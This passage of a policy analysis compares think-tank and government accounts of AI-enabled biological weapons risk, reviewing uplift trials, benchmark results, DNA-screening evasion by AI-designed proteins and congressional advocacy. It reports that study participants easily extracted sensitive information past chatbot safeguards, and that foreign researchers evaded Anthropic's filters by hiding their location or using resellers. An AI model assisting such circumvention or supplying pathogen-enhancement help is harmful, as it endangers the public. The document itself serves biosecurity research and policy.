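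He proposes that the United States build an intelligence capability to monitor public forums and the dark web for people adapting open models for dangerous purposes, and that it not rule out exchanging findings with China. He also wants the United States to seek common standards for screening what private laboratories make, first with allies and then, in good faith, with China and other adversaries.

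The screening proposal is the better of the two because it would protect both countries against the same terrorists, require no exchange of secrets, and remove the advantage that a careless supplier now has. Sharing intelligence is much harder, because a government that warns the other that someone has made an open model dangerous also reveals that it can be done, and perhaps how. The commissioners have a fair complaint here too, since China withheld information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

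Both sides of the argument can cite the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union successfully worked together to eradicate smallpox while the Soviet military was producing the virus as a weapon. Rivals can cooperate against a common danger, but their cooperation isn't evidence of good intentions.

Prospects for cooperation with China looked poor in 2025. Eric Rosenbach of Harvard's Belfer Center, a former Pentagon chief of staff, told NBC DFW that cooperation was unlikely on anything and in some ways "least likely on biotech and AI." Still, one of the commission's four principles is to work with other countries on biosafety and biosecurity standards, "including China where prudent." Experts from both countries have at least agreed on a text in the unofficial dialogue that CNAS helps to run.

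### How the contest changes policy

People who see a contest with China tend to favor industrial spending and data protection. NSCEB's scorecard *U.S. vs. China* (June 2026) compares the two governments on strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. It has no row for biosafety, biosecurity or the testing of AI models. A senator who used it to set priorities would fund factories and databases, perhaps rightly, but would not learn from it that the country had any problem with misuse.

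The meaning of "biosecurity" has also begun to shift. The Mondaq summary lists it among Washington's three concerns about Chinese biotechnology, and uses the term to cover both Chinese access to Americans' genetic and health data and poorly supervised laboratories, such as an illegal one that Chinese nationals ran in California. An unlicensed laboratory full of infectious agents is a biosecurity problem by any definition, but access to health records is mainly a privacy and espionage issue.

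This shift affects what the new data rules would protect. In its recommendation on China, the commission defines sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or a group of people. That covers a patient's genome but not the genome of a dangerous virus, which identifies nobody. Evo's developers removed that kind of virus data from their training set to make the model safer. The September bill on biological data has a similar emphasis. A government could carry out the commission's policy fully, keep every American genome out of Chinese hands, and still publish a well-organized collection of virus data for anyone to train on. The planned Web of Biological Data would have access controls from the beginning, so officials could fix this easily by deciding early that some data are sensitive because of what they could help someone make.

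CNAS and one of the FAS memos proposed that cloud laboratories check their customers, and the NSCEB wants the government to pay for more of these laboratories. Its proposal covers planning and grants, and the grants could also easily require customer screening.

Testing of AI models has survived in Washington partly because its justification has shifted toward competition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race," includes tests of models for national security risks and stricter screening of DNA orders, both under a heading about American leadership in diplomacy and security. Supporters of testing thus gained a place in the plan of an administration that dislikes regulation. But an official who values tests because they help American companies win may lose interest when a test delays an American product. Work on competition and work on safety could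 also draw on the same staff, because the NSCEB's data standards would fall to NIST, which already works on DNA screening.

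## Where do their accounts of the risk differ, and what does the evidence support?

The NSCEB mainly fears that the United States will lose its lead in biotechnology, while the six policy organizations fear, in different ways, that someone will cause an outbreak. The table gives the main position in each body's reports.

| Organization | Actor feared | AI tool feared | Where intervention works best | Preferred remedy | Urgency |
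|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Novices and experts who intend harm, and careless scientists | Chatbots for novices, design tools for experts | No single point; the whole path | A menu of safeguards, unranked | Gaps need closing with or without AI |
| CSR | Governments weighing a biological weapon | None in particular; AI mainly helps defenders | After a pathogen reaches people | Early warning, fast vaccines, public exercises | High, but not because of AI |
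| FAS | Newcomers with little skill, and experts who gain more power | Chatbots and design tools, especially in combination | Suppliers and services between the model and the laboratory | Fast uplift tests, DNA screening, managed access | Act now, though the timing is uncertain |
| Commission on Biodefense | Anyone, from governments to individuals | Advanced chatbots, design tools, open models | Before a model's release, and where designs become physical | Federal investment in defensive AI and model testing | High; AI has already changed the threat |
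| CNAS (2024) | Nonstate groups first | Chatbots that help with failed experiments | DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories, backed by outbreak response | Screening, model tests, flexible biodefense | AI's effect marginal so far; four capabilities to watch |
| CSIS (2025) | Terrorists, including people with little training | Chatbots soon, design tools within several years | Before an attacker has a weapon | Money for federal testing, and AI-based screening | High and near-term |
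| NSCEB (2025) | China, as a competitor | None; the fear is falling behind in AI for biology | Research, data and investment | At least $15 billion, and limits on Chinese suppliers | Three years to act |

Many of these positions are compatible. CSR's leaders concentrate on the response because they are thinking of attacks by governments, while Adamson and Allen of CSIS look for earlier points to stop an attack because they are thinking of terrorists. An official could accept both accounts and fund both remedies. The NSCEB's position is a different kind of claim, because experiments on how much a chatbot helps a terrorist could not confirm or refute the idea that China is winning.

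The organizations disagree on two factual questions. The first is how much a chatbot helps a beginner. CNAS called AI's effect marginal in 2024, CSIS in 2025 expected a large effect soon, and the Commission on Biodefense wrote in 2026 as if that effect had already arrived. The second is how far the difficulty of laboratory work still protects the public. Batalis of CSET thought in 2023 that this difficulty would stop many beginners, while Adamson and Allen think the protection is weakening. Most researchers studying these questions have had people or AI models answer questions or write plans, and very few have tested beginners in a laboratory.

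### Tests of answers and plans

The best-known test of models' answers is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 beat nearly all the experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released it in April 2025. It has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. About three dozen leading virologists took portions of it and averaged 22 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Their score was low partly because the format requires identifying every correct statement in a set of four to ten. By the spring of 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 percent on their own.

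A model that does well on this test can answer questions that specialists wrote in their own terms. A beginner using the model also has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognize a bad answer. So researchers at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio added people to the test.

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and the rest had science or engineering backgrounds. They worked on eight sets of problems related to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest, using either several leading chatbots or the internet alone. Those with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those without. They also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores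 existed. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the companies' safeguards.

Beginners with chatbots were four times as accurate as those without, but they still scored only 28 percent on the virology test. The models often did better alone than with a person using them, so the beginners were not getting the best answers available. Everyone knew whether they had AI, and some had worked in AI testing before, so they may have gained more from the chatbots than a typical beginner would. The study did not include any laboratory work.

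Trials in which people plan an attack come closer to what an attacker would do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic. Two groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model gave notable help, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. RAND and OpenAI had run comparable exercises with earlier models and found little or no effect.

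Anthropic has since repeated such trials with stronger models and more highly trained people. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants wrote virology procedures. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete procedure. Participants did better with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6, which suggests that trials of this size are noisy and that a change from one model to the next may mean little. In a second trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a companion summary, graders found no plan that had benefited greatly from the model and was also likely to work. The model could not reliably distinguish workable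 approaches from unworkable ones.

### A trial in a laboratory

Tests of this kind cannot show whether AI would let a novice do laboratory work they otherwise could not. One of the researchers who ran a trial to find out described this limitation in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. That trial, reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is the largest public one of its kind. They write that the question "remains understudied," citing, among other works, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts.

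Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, eight weeks in a working biology laboratory to attempt five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that scientists use in gene therapy. Active Site randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone, with AI blocked, or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Participants received only safety training and a short course on using AI, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

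The team's preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that could easily be chance.

The results for partial progress are more favorable to AI. About 69 percent of the people with chatbots succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 percent and 63 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

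After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85 percent. This analysis deserves less weight than one they had committed to beforehand, because there are many ways to combine data and some will look better by luck.

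The low completion rates also made the trial less informative than its size suggests. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't distinguish a modest benefit from none, though it makes a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely.

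The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies have reason to welcome a result like this one. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the assessors didn't know which study group had produced each sample, so a funder would have had little opportunity to influence the outcome.

An attacker would face some problems that the participants did not, because Active Site gave them the building, equipment and supplies, and they did not have to connect the separate tasks into one project. In other ways the participants had a harder time. They worked alone for four hours a day, could not study at home, and had to stop after eight weeks, and some barely used the chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

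In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become about twice as likely if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. A fivefold effect is nearly double the largest that Hong and colleagues consider plausible for mid-2025 models. The forecast is only a judgment, but it suggests that even a large improvement in beginners' laboratory work would raise the danger by a smaller proportion, presumably because few beginners want to cause an outbreak.

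### How stronger plans can coexist with no more finished work

In its July 2026 update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense claimed that controlled trials had shown AI helping people write stronger weapons plans. It gave no source, though Anthropic's trials fit the description. It did not mention the laboratory trial, which had been public for five months.

Both results can be true because a plan is a piece of writing, and chatbots are best at producing writing. A grader may overlook a confident mistake in a plan or take off one mark for it, but the same mistake can ruin a laboratory experiment. Hong and colleagues found that people with chatbots sent their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to have asked for the right ones. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

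Better planning matters most if poor planning is what has been stopping people. That may be true for some, since more people in the AI group started the tasks. If that pattern held outside the trial, chatbots might lead to more attempts without many more successes. The extra attempts would still be a problem for the police, and some could hurt people.

The Commission's members also wrote that "that gap closed" within months as models improved, but they did not explain which gap they meant. If they meant the gap between novices and experts, the question-and-answer tests support them. The laboratory trial cannot settle the point because it included no experts for comparison. In calling for repeatable uplift trials, the members cite the Virology Capabilities Test in an endnote. That test compares models with experts and does not measure what a person gains from using a model.

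### The skeptics and their critics

Skeptics make several arguments, the most familiar of which is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Staff at the Federation of American Scientists support it by citing "Apathy and Hyperbole Cloud the Real Risks of AI Bioweapons," a September 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Filippa Lentzos, Jez Littlewood, Hailey Wingo and Alberto Muti. The title criticizes complacency as well as alarm, so the article is poor support for dismissing the danger.

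A second argument is that AI could make a few steps easy and an attempt to build a weapon would probably still fail. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that someone with an even chance at each of seven successive steps has less than a 1 percent chance of completing them all. She adds that the laboratory trial covered only a fraction of the work, used a virus simpler than influenza, and did not cover using a weapon.

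Her arithmetic also weakens her argument. If AI improved all seven steps by the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated, the chance of success at each step would rise from 50 to 70 percent, and the chance of completing all seven would rise roughly tenfold, to about 8 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that AI helps equally with each, and neither is likely to be true. The trial found no such multiplication across its three core tasks. But a skeptic who relies on the number of steps has to assume that AI will keep helping with only a few of them.

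The trial gives mixed support to the argument from tacit knowledge. Consistent with the skeptics' view, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because people can learn to handle delicate cells by watching someone do it. But more than half of the participants without AI succeeded at growing cells, a task that specialists had expected to require a teacher. Some of the hands-on skills an attacker would need may be easier to learn than biologists assume, with or without a chatbot.

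SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the chatbots. They concluded that the models frequently gave wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding people back, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, similarly told journalists quoted by Hindustan Times that the models would quickly produce plausible but wrong answers. A better chatbot would change little if the obstacle was poor hands-on skill, but if it was bad advice, each new model could remove some of it and the result from the summer of 2025 would go out of date quickly.

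Early skeptics also said that a chatbot tells people nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting an organized answer to one question and searching for the pieces and probably failing. The study by Zhang and colleagues supports him because it compared people who had only the internet with people who also had chatbots.

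The last argument is about motive. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people do not want to kill strangers, and those who do rarely have the scientific training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the ability to people who have only the motive, and he thinks there may be many of them. Neither man has a count, and uplift trials can't provide one because their participants are volunteers who take part for pay, not people who want to kill.

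### Design tools and the screening study

There is less evidence on biological design tools because nobody has run a comparable trial of them. The most influential study is still by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, whose AI-redesigned proteins got past most commercial screening programs until the researchers supplied fixes.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says each rewritten protein "retained its function," which overstates the evidence. The team predicted the proteins' function on computers and did not make them. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not work. A single protein is also very different from a contagious virus. The study is good evidence that screening software needs frequent updates, but poor evidence that an attacker could have used the gap.

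But the predictions are improving. Jason Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI in his research, describes the change in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). In 2022, by his account, about one in a thousand AI-designed proteins meant to bind to a particular target worked when scientists made them. By 2025 the best methods succeeded about half the time. The designs that work are not much better than before, but a small team can now find them without years of testing. This should worry people who count on high costs to limit the number of capable groups.

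Kaelber places his view between what he calls the "AI doomer" view and that of the biologists who dismiss the subject. He thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent a wholly new one or replace the supplies a laboratory has to buy. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion about new pathogens in 2025, though scientists have since grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory.

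He concludes that the main defense is being able to stop pandemics of known viruses, which is close to CSR's position. He also doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would prevent biological threats, because biologists do the relevant design work with other tools. This is a reasonable view of skilled attackers, but it doesn't address the beginners CSIS worries about, who would need a chatbot's explanations before they could use a design tool.

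### What AI developers have found

AI companies test whether their models have reached thresholds, the levels of ability at which the companies promise stronger protections. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and the higher threshold, CB-2, covers help with new ones. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is more serious than anything the policy organizations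 could cite when CNAS wrote in 2024. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, relied mostly on written work and expert opinion, and treated CB-1 as reached partly as a precaution. Its threshold findings are therefore weaker evidence than a laboratory trial, though far more current.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added evidence from real use. It describes five cases in which researchers outside the United States used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The work concerned a mosquito-borne virus, bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, venoms, and toxins. All five cases involved people in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, who hid their location or went through resellers.

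Anthropic's filters did well where they were designed to work. They blocked the first requests about the mosquito-borne virus and limited the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. They let most of the other work through. In the smallpox-family case, Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, partly because the project was about weakening a virus. The venom project was meant to develop painkillers and other medicines. The same work could help someone who wanted to cause harm, and a filter that checks one request at a time cannot tell what the user intends.

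Anthropic sees these cases as evidence that researchers connected to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its controls, often knowing that their work could be misused. It does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and it denies that the cases show an imminent threat. Its staff examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in such states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

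Kaelber summarizes the cases less carefully, as users seeking help "enhancing pathogens or toxins," which does not fit the grant application about weakening a virus. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and agents involved, partly to protect people who may be innocent, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. Its remedy of limiting advanced biology features to vetted users would serve public safety but also benefit the company commercially. These problems do not make the account false, but it is one company's interpretation of private conversations.

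The most important detail for the policy organizations is that the users were trained scientists, several with state support and at least some with access to laboratories. They resemble the skilled actors whom FAS staff expect AI to make more powerful and the careless scientists listed by CSET and CNAS, but not the untrained terrorists in the CSIS report. Untrained terrorists may be absent from the cases because they are rare, because the filters turned them away, or because Anthropic chose its most striking cases and those involved trained scientists.

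### Which reports have aged

CSET's 2023 explainer and the NSCEB's 2024 white paper on misuse have the oldest evidence, and both describe chatbots that had not yet matched virologists on troubleshooting questions. Batalis's advice to match each rule to a particular user and tool still holds, but her estimate of how much a chatbot helps a beginner is too low for written work.

Later tests of answers and plans contradict CNAS's description of AI's effect as "marginal." The word would be fair, though, for the small effect found in the one large test of physical work, which used models released a year after the CNAS report. Drexel and Withers could not have known this, since none of the four studies they cited tested physical work.

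The January 2026 FAS report mixes old and newer evidence. Two of its briefing papers rely on the RAND and OpenAI exercises, though one adds that Anthropic had since tightened its protections. The summary of the discussion relies less on any single result. It warns against overconfidence in either direction, which is consistent with both the Zhang and the Hong results, published a month later.

Adamson and Allen of CSIS were right about the direction of change. Since their report, scores on the virology test have risen and Anthropic has treated a threshold as reached. They also predicted that chatbots would soon make bioterrorism much easier, but their evidence about beginners came from plans and answers rather than laboratory work. While CSIS was preparing to publish, 77 beginners with unrestricted models were mostly failing to finish basic laboratory tasks set by Active Site.

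The Commission's update has the most current evidence on plans but leaves out the laboratory trial. CSR's main argument predates ChatGPT and depends very little on what a chatbot can do.

The laboratory trial is also becoming outdated. Its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Models' scores on written tests have kept rising since, and beginners are getting more practice with chatbots. No one has published a comparable trial with the models of 2026, so officials estimating how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory today have to extrapolate from a group of mostly Boston-area undergraduates in the summer of 2025.

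## How do these organizations reach Congress and the agencies?

Staff at these organizations testify at hearings, brief congressional aides, answer agencies' requests for comment, help draft bills and take government jobs. Testimony is the most visible of these activities, though it may not be the most effective.

### Testimony

On December 17, 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology." Most of the six organizations had published on that subject, but apparently none supplied a witness. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes two witnesses, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Matthew McKnight of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses*, an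 unofficial list, lists both of them along with James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, and Fiona Havers, who used to track hospital admissions for respiratory viruses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Diggans and Havers were probably the rest of the panel. By custom the majority party picks most witnesses and the minority picks at least one, so an expert usually needs an ally on one party's staff to testify.

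Pannu had links to some of the six, and she helped write the 2024 response to the NSCEB that FAS also signed. In her written *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025), she asked Congress to let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, decide which few biological models are dangerous enough to need oversight, and to require it to revise the definition at least every six months. She also asked for money for CAISI to track chatbots, agents and laboratory robots; a White House framework for restricting some biological data; and a law on made-to-order DNA. Another request concerned the National Institutes of Health's biosafety rules, which assume that a scientist chooses each genetic change. When an AI model makes the choices, the rules don't make clear when a biosafety expert should review the design.

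Pannu's first request was similar to one CSET had made to the White House nine months earlier, to define which AI capabilities pose biological risks, but she credited a National Academies workshop for the idea of an official list. Several groups were asking for the same thing, so the similarity doesn't establish that CSET influenced her, and the witness list doesn't show who thought of it first.

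McKnight mostly answered questions by describing tools his company, Ginkgo, works on. When a member asked about early warning, he described sampling at airports and software that assesses whether an organism has been genetically engineered. According to Pannu's statement, Ginkgo had announced a $47 million government contract that month to build an automated laboratory. McKnight's answers may well have been right, but he gave them to people who influence what the government buys.

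House witnesses have to disclose some of these interests. On the form that Drew Endy of the Hoover Institution filed for a June 2025 hearing (Endy (2025), in *Truth in Testimony and False Statements Form*), witnesses list federal grants, federal contracts, and foreign government payments from the previous 36 months that relate to the hearing. A think tank's witness could list all of these without mentioning a foundation or an AI company that pays for the work.

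The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense tries to persuade Congress to schedule hearings. Its *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) gives a topic, the relevant committees and suggested witnesses for each recommendation, and an aide planning a hearing could copy most of a page. The Commission's director, Asha George, was due to testify about attacks on food and farming before a House Homeland Security subcommittee on September 16, 2025, according to the Commission's *Commission Executive Director Dr. Asha M. George to Testify Before House Subcommittee* (2025). The Commission has studied that subject for much longer than AI.

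A hearing doesn't guarantee that members will pay attention to its subject. At the December hearing, Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, opened by saying that he could not "play along" with the Republicans' "alternate reality" and turned to health insurance (Pallone 2025, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, came closer to the topic, arguing that the administration had left the country less prepared for any pandemic, whether natural or made with AI (Clarke 2025, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*).

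### Briefings and events

Private meetings give an organization more time with officials and leave less of a record. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says its June 2025 roundtable included staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, as well as officials from the NSCEB. Aides are a sensible audience because they write the memos and questions that members use. FAS did not publish who said what, so outsiders cannot tell whether the aides spoke or learned anything they later used.

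In May 2026 FAS held a forum on the subject on Capitol Hill. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) lists two Republican members of the House, Don Bacon and Rich McCormick, among the participants, along with Lim and Stephenson of FAS, Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute and Caroline Baxter of CSR. The forum followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. For the gala that evening, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Gala* (2026) adds two Democrats, Senator Elissa Slotkin and Representative Bill Foster. The program also included an industry award for Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' group that helped fund the Active Site trial. Both pages date from before the event, so they show whom FAS expected but don't confirm who came.

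Bacon and McCormick were already interested in the subject. Bacon chaired a subcommittee that heard from the NSCEB in April 2025, and McCormick has questioned agencies about biotechnology. Meeting people like them is useful because they may sponsor a bill, but it is poor evidence that FAS changed anyone's mind.

The Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) has worked with the BIOTech Caucus, an informal group of members of Congress. The caucus can't approve legislation, but its members can sponsor it. *Harnessing AI and Robotics to Strengthen America's Biotechnology Leadership and Security*, from CSR and a research consortium, invites people to a panel on cloud laboratories and AI. It presents these laboratories mainly as a way to extend American leadership and mentions governance challenges second. CNAS and one of the FAS memos had treated cloud laboratories as a place to check customers. CSR's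 emphasis probably suits members of Congress who worry more about China than about terrorists.

According to CGSR, participants in the Livermore workshop noted a "near absence" of people working between government and the companies that develop biotechnology, and thought the national security laboratories had helped to connect the two. CSR's 2019 workshop with Sandia is an example. CGSR is part of one of these laboratories, which may make it more inclined to see their value.

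### Written comments

Agencies often publish a request for information before writing guidance, and anyone may respond. This channel leaves the best record because readers can compare what an organization asked for with what the agency did.

In December 2024, CSET sent the US AI Safety Institute a comment that pointed the agency to Batalis's toolkit and separated tests of what a model can do from tests of whether its abilities are useful to a malicious person (Batalis and Venkatram 2024, *RFI Response*). Batalis and Venkatram also objected to the agency's definition of the models it was asking about, which covered those meant for legitimate purposes that "may output potentially harmful designs," because every chemical or biological model fits that description. For example, a model that makes proteins more stable works the same way on a medicine and a toxin. A model that does badly on a test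 of toxin design might simply be bad at designing proteins.

This advice is useful to someone writing a test, but a congressional hearing would hardly have had time for it. On data, Batalis and Venkatram took a different position from the one Pannu gave Congress a year later. They doubted that officials could draw a clear line around risky data and warned that removing some of it could leave a model with a blind spot, so they encouraged the government to build better databases instead of restricting them. Pannu, citing the NSCEB and more than 100 scientists, wanted controls on a narrow set of data. CSET accepted that a small subset, such as certain genetic elements from regulated pathogens, might be definable. That makes the positions closer than they sound, but an official could still cite the disagreement as a reason to do nothing.

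In early 2025 the White House science office asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. CSET summarized its submission in 12 recommendations, one of which was to include AI in broader biosecurity safeguards. CNAS staff responded with *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri and Depp, 2025). According to a comparison by Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, CNAS and CSET both wanted a national database of AI incidents. Like Google, both also asked the government to work with private laboratories and intelligence agencies on threats that included chemical and biological ones. The office published more than 10,000 comments, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. When several organizations request the same idea, its inclusion in the plan is weak evidence of any one organization's influence.

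The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan contains one of the center's main recommendations, on screening DNA orders. It adds that parts of the plan repeat a May 2025 executive order, which renewed a requirement from President Biden's revoked order.

### Bill text and the limits on lobbying

The best-documented case of help with legislation is the NSCEB, whose staff spent a year helping turn its plan into bills. Private organizations' help is harder to trace because a bill names its sponsors but not the people who suggested its wording.

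Private organizations also face legal limits. CSR, FAS, CNAS, CSIS, the Atlantic Council and Georgetown are tax-exempt charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation, may not be a substantial part of their work, and they may not support or oppose candidates at all. Telling a legislator or an aide about a problem is education, even if the conversation is one-sided. It becomes lobbying when the speaker refers to a specific bill or legislative proposal and takes a position on it. The table shows the usual treatment of common activities.

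| Activity | Lobbying under tax law? |
|---|---|
| Publishing a report that analyzes a bill and reaches a conclusion | No, if readers get enough facts to judge for themselves and no direct appeal to contact Congress |
| Testifying at a committee's written invitation | No, this counts as technical advice |
| Commenting on an agency's guidance or rules | No, because these are not legislation |
| Drafting bill text at a committee's written request | No, for the same reason as testimony |
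| Drafting bill text for one member to introduce | Usually yes |
| Urging an aide to support a particular bill | Yes |
| Urging the public to contact Congress about a bill | Yes, and a tighter limit applies |

The word "substantial" is vague, so the law lets charities choose a numerical limit instead. They may spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their annual budget on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. CSR spends about $6.5 million a year, so its limit would be roughly $475,000 if it had chosen this option, enough to pay for several full-time lobbyists. When an organization is part of a larger one, the limit applies to the parent, so CSET's lobbying would count toward Georgetown's total and the Commission's toward the Atlantic Council's.

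The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an organization to register if it employs someone who spends at least a fifth of their time lobbying and its lobbying spending passes a threshold. The law covers contacts with Congress and senior executive branch officials, but not testimony or answers to a published request for comment.

These rules help explain why so much of the organizations' output consists of options and general recommendations. FAS staff offered their 2026 options "for discussion purposes" because the meeting had not voted on them, but the phrase also kept the report well within what the rules treat as educational. Analysts can still be persuasive under the rules, for example by explaining to an aide why voluntary screening fails and letting the aide come up with the idea of a bill.

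### Moving between government and think tanks

Former officials know which office can act on a proposal, and their old colleagues are more likely to return their calls. The Commission on Biodefense consists largely of such people. Its co-chairs, Ridge and Shalala, are former cabinet secretaries. It also includes Fred Upton, a former chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Anna Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley until January 2025 and was the senior Democrat on that committee's health subcommittee. The committee held the December hearing, but no one from the Commission was a witness.

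As chairman, Upton took the committee's health staff to the University of Michigan, where he had studied, so that researchers could tell them how to shape the 21st Century Cures Act, a major law on medical research. He described the visit on April 10, 2026, when he brought the Commission to the same campus, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026). The researchers had this access because Upton knew and liked the university, and a university without such a graduate would have found it harder to get.

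Eshoo joined the Commission in September 2025, about eight months after leaving office, according to the Atlantic Council. Federal law bars former House members from lobbying Congress on someone else's behalf for a year, so she could advise the Commission immediately but could not yet lobby her former colleagues for it. Panjabi became a full commissioner in February 2026. The Atlantic Council (2026) quoted him as saying he had found the Commission's work "incredibly helpful" at the White House. He was in a position to know, but he was joining the body he praised, and he did not name a decision that its work had changed.

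CSET provides the clearest example of advisers who became officials. Its founder, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research office. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, then left in 2022 to run RAND. CSET's 2020 recommendations on AI and emerging technology were meant for "the next presidential administration" and included targeted export controls. *CSET Publishes AI Policy Recommendations for the Next Administration* (Hannas, Flagg and colleagues, 2020) lists Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan among the contributors, and both joined Biden's National Security Council staff. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Chhabra and Khan were in a position to help carry out a policy they had recommended, though many other officials also wanted the controls, which concerned chips rather than pathogens.

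At CSR, people have mostly moved the other way, from government to the think tank. Weber ran the Pentagon's programs against nuclear, chemical and biological threats for more than five years under President Obama, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Hon. Andy Weber*. He also helped drive the program that secured weapons in former Soviet states. Parthemore helped oversee the destruction of American chemical weapons, according to Lawfare's *Christine Parthemore*. Their request that the Pentagon restore its Biological Threat Reduction Program was therefore partly a defense of work Weber had helped build. He knows better than most people what the program can do, but he is also less likely than an outsider to conclude that it should end.

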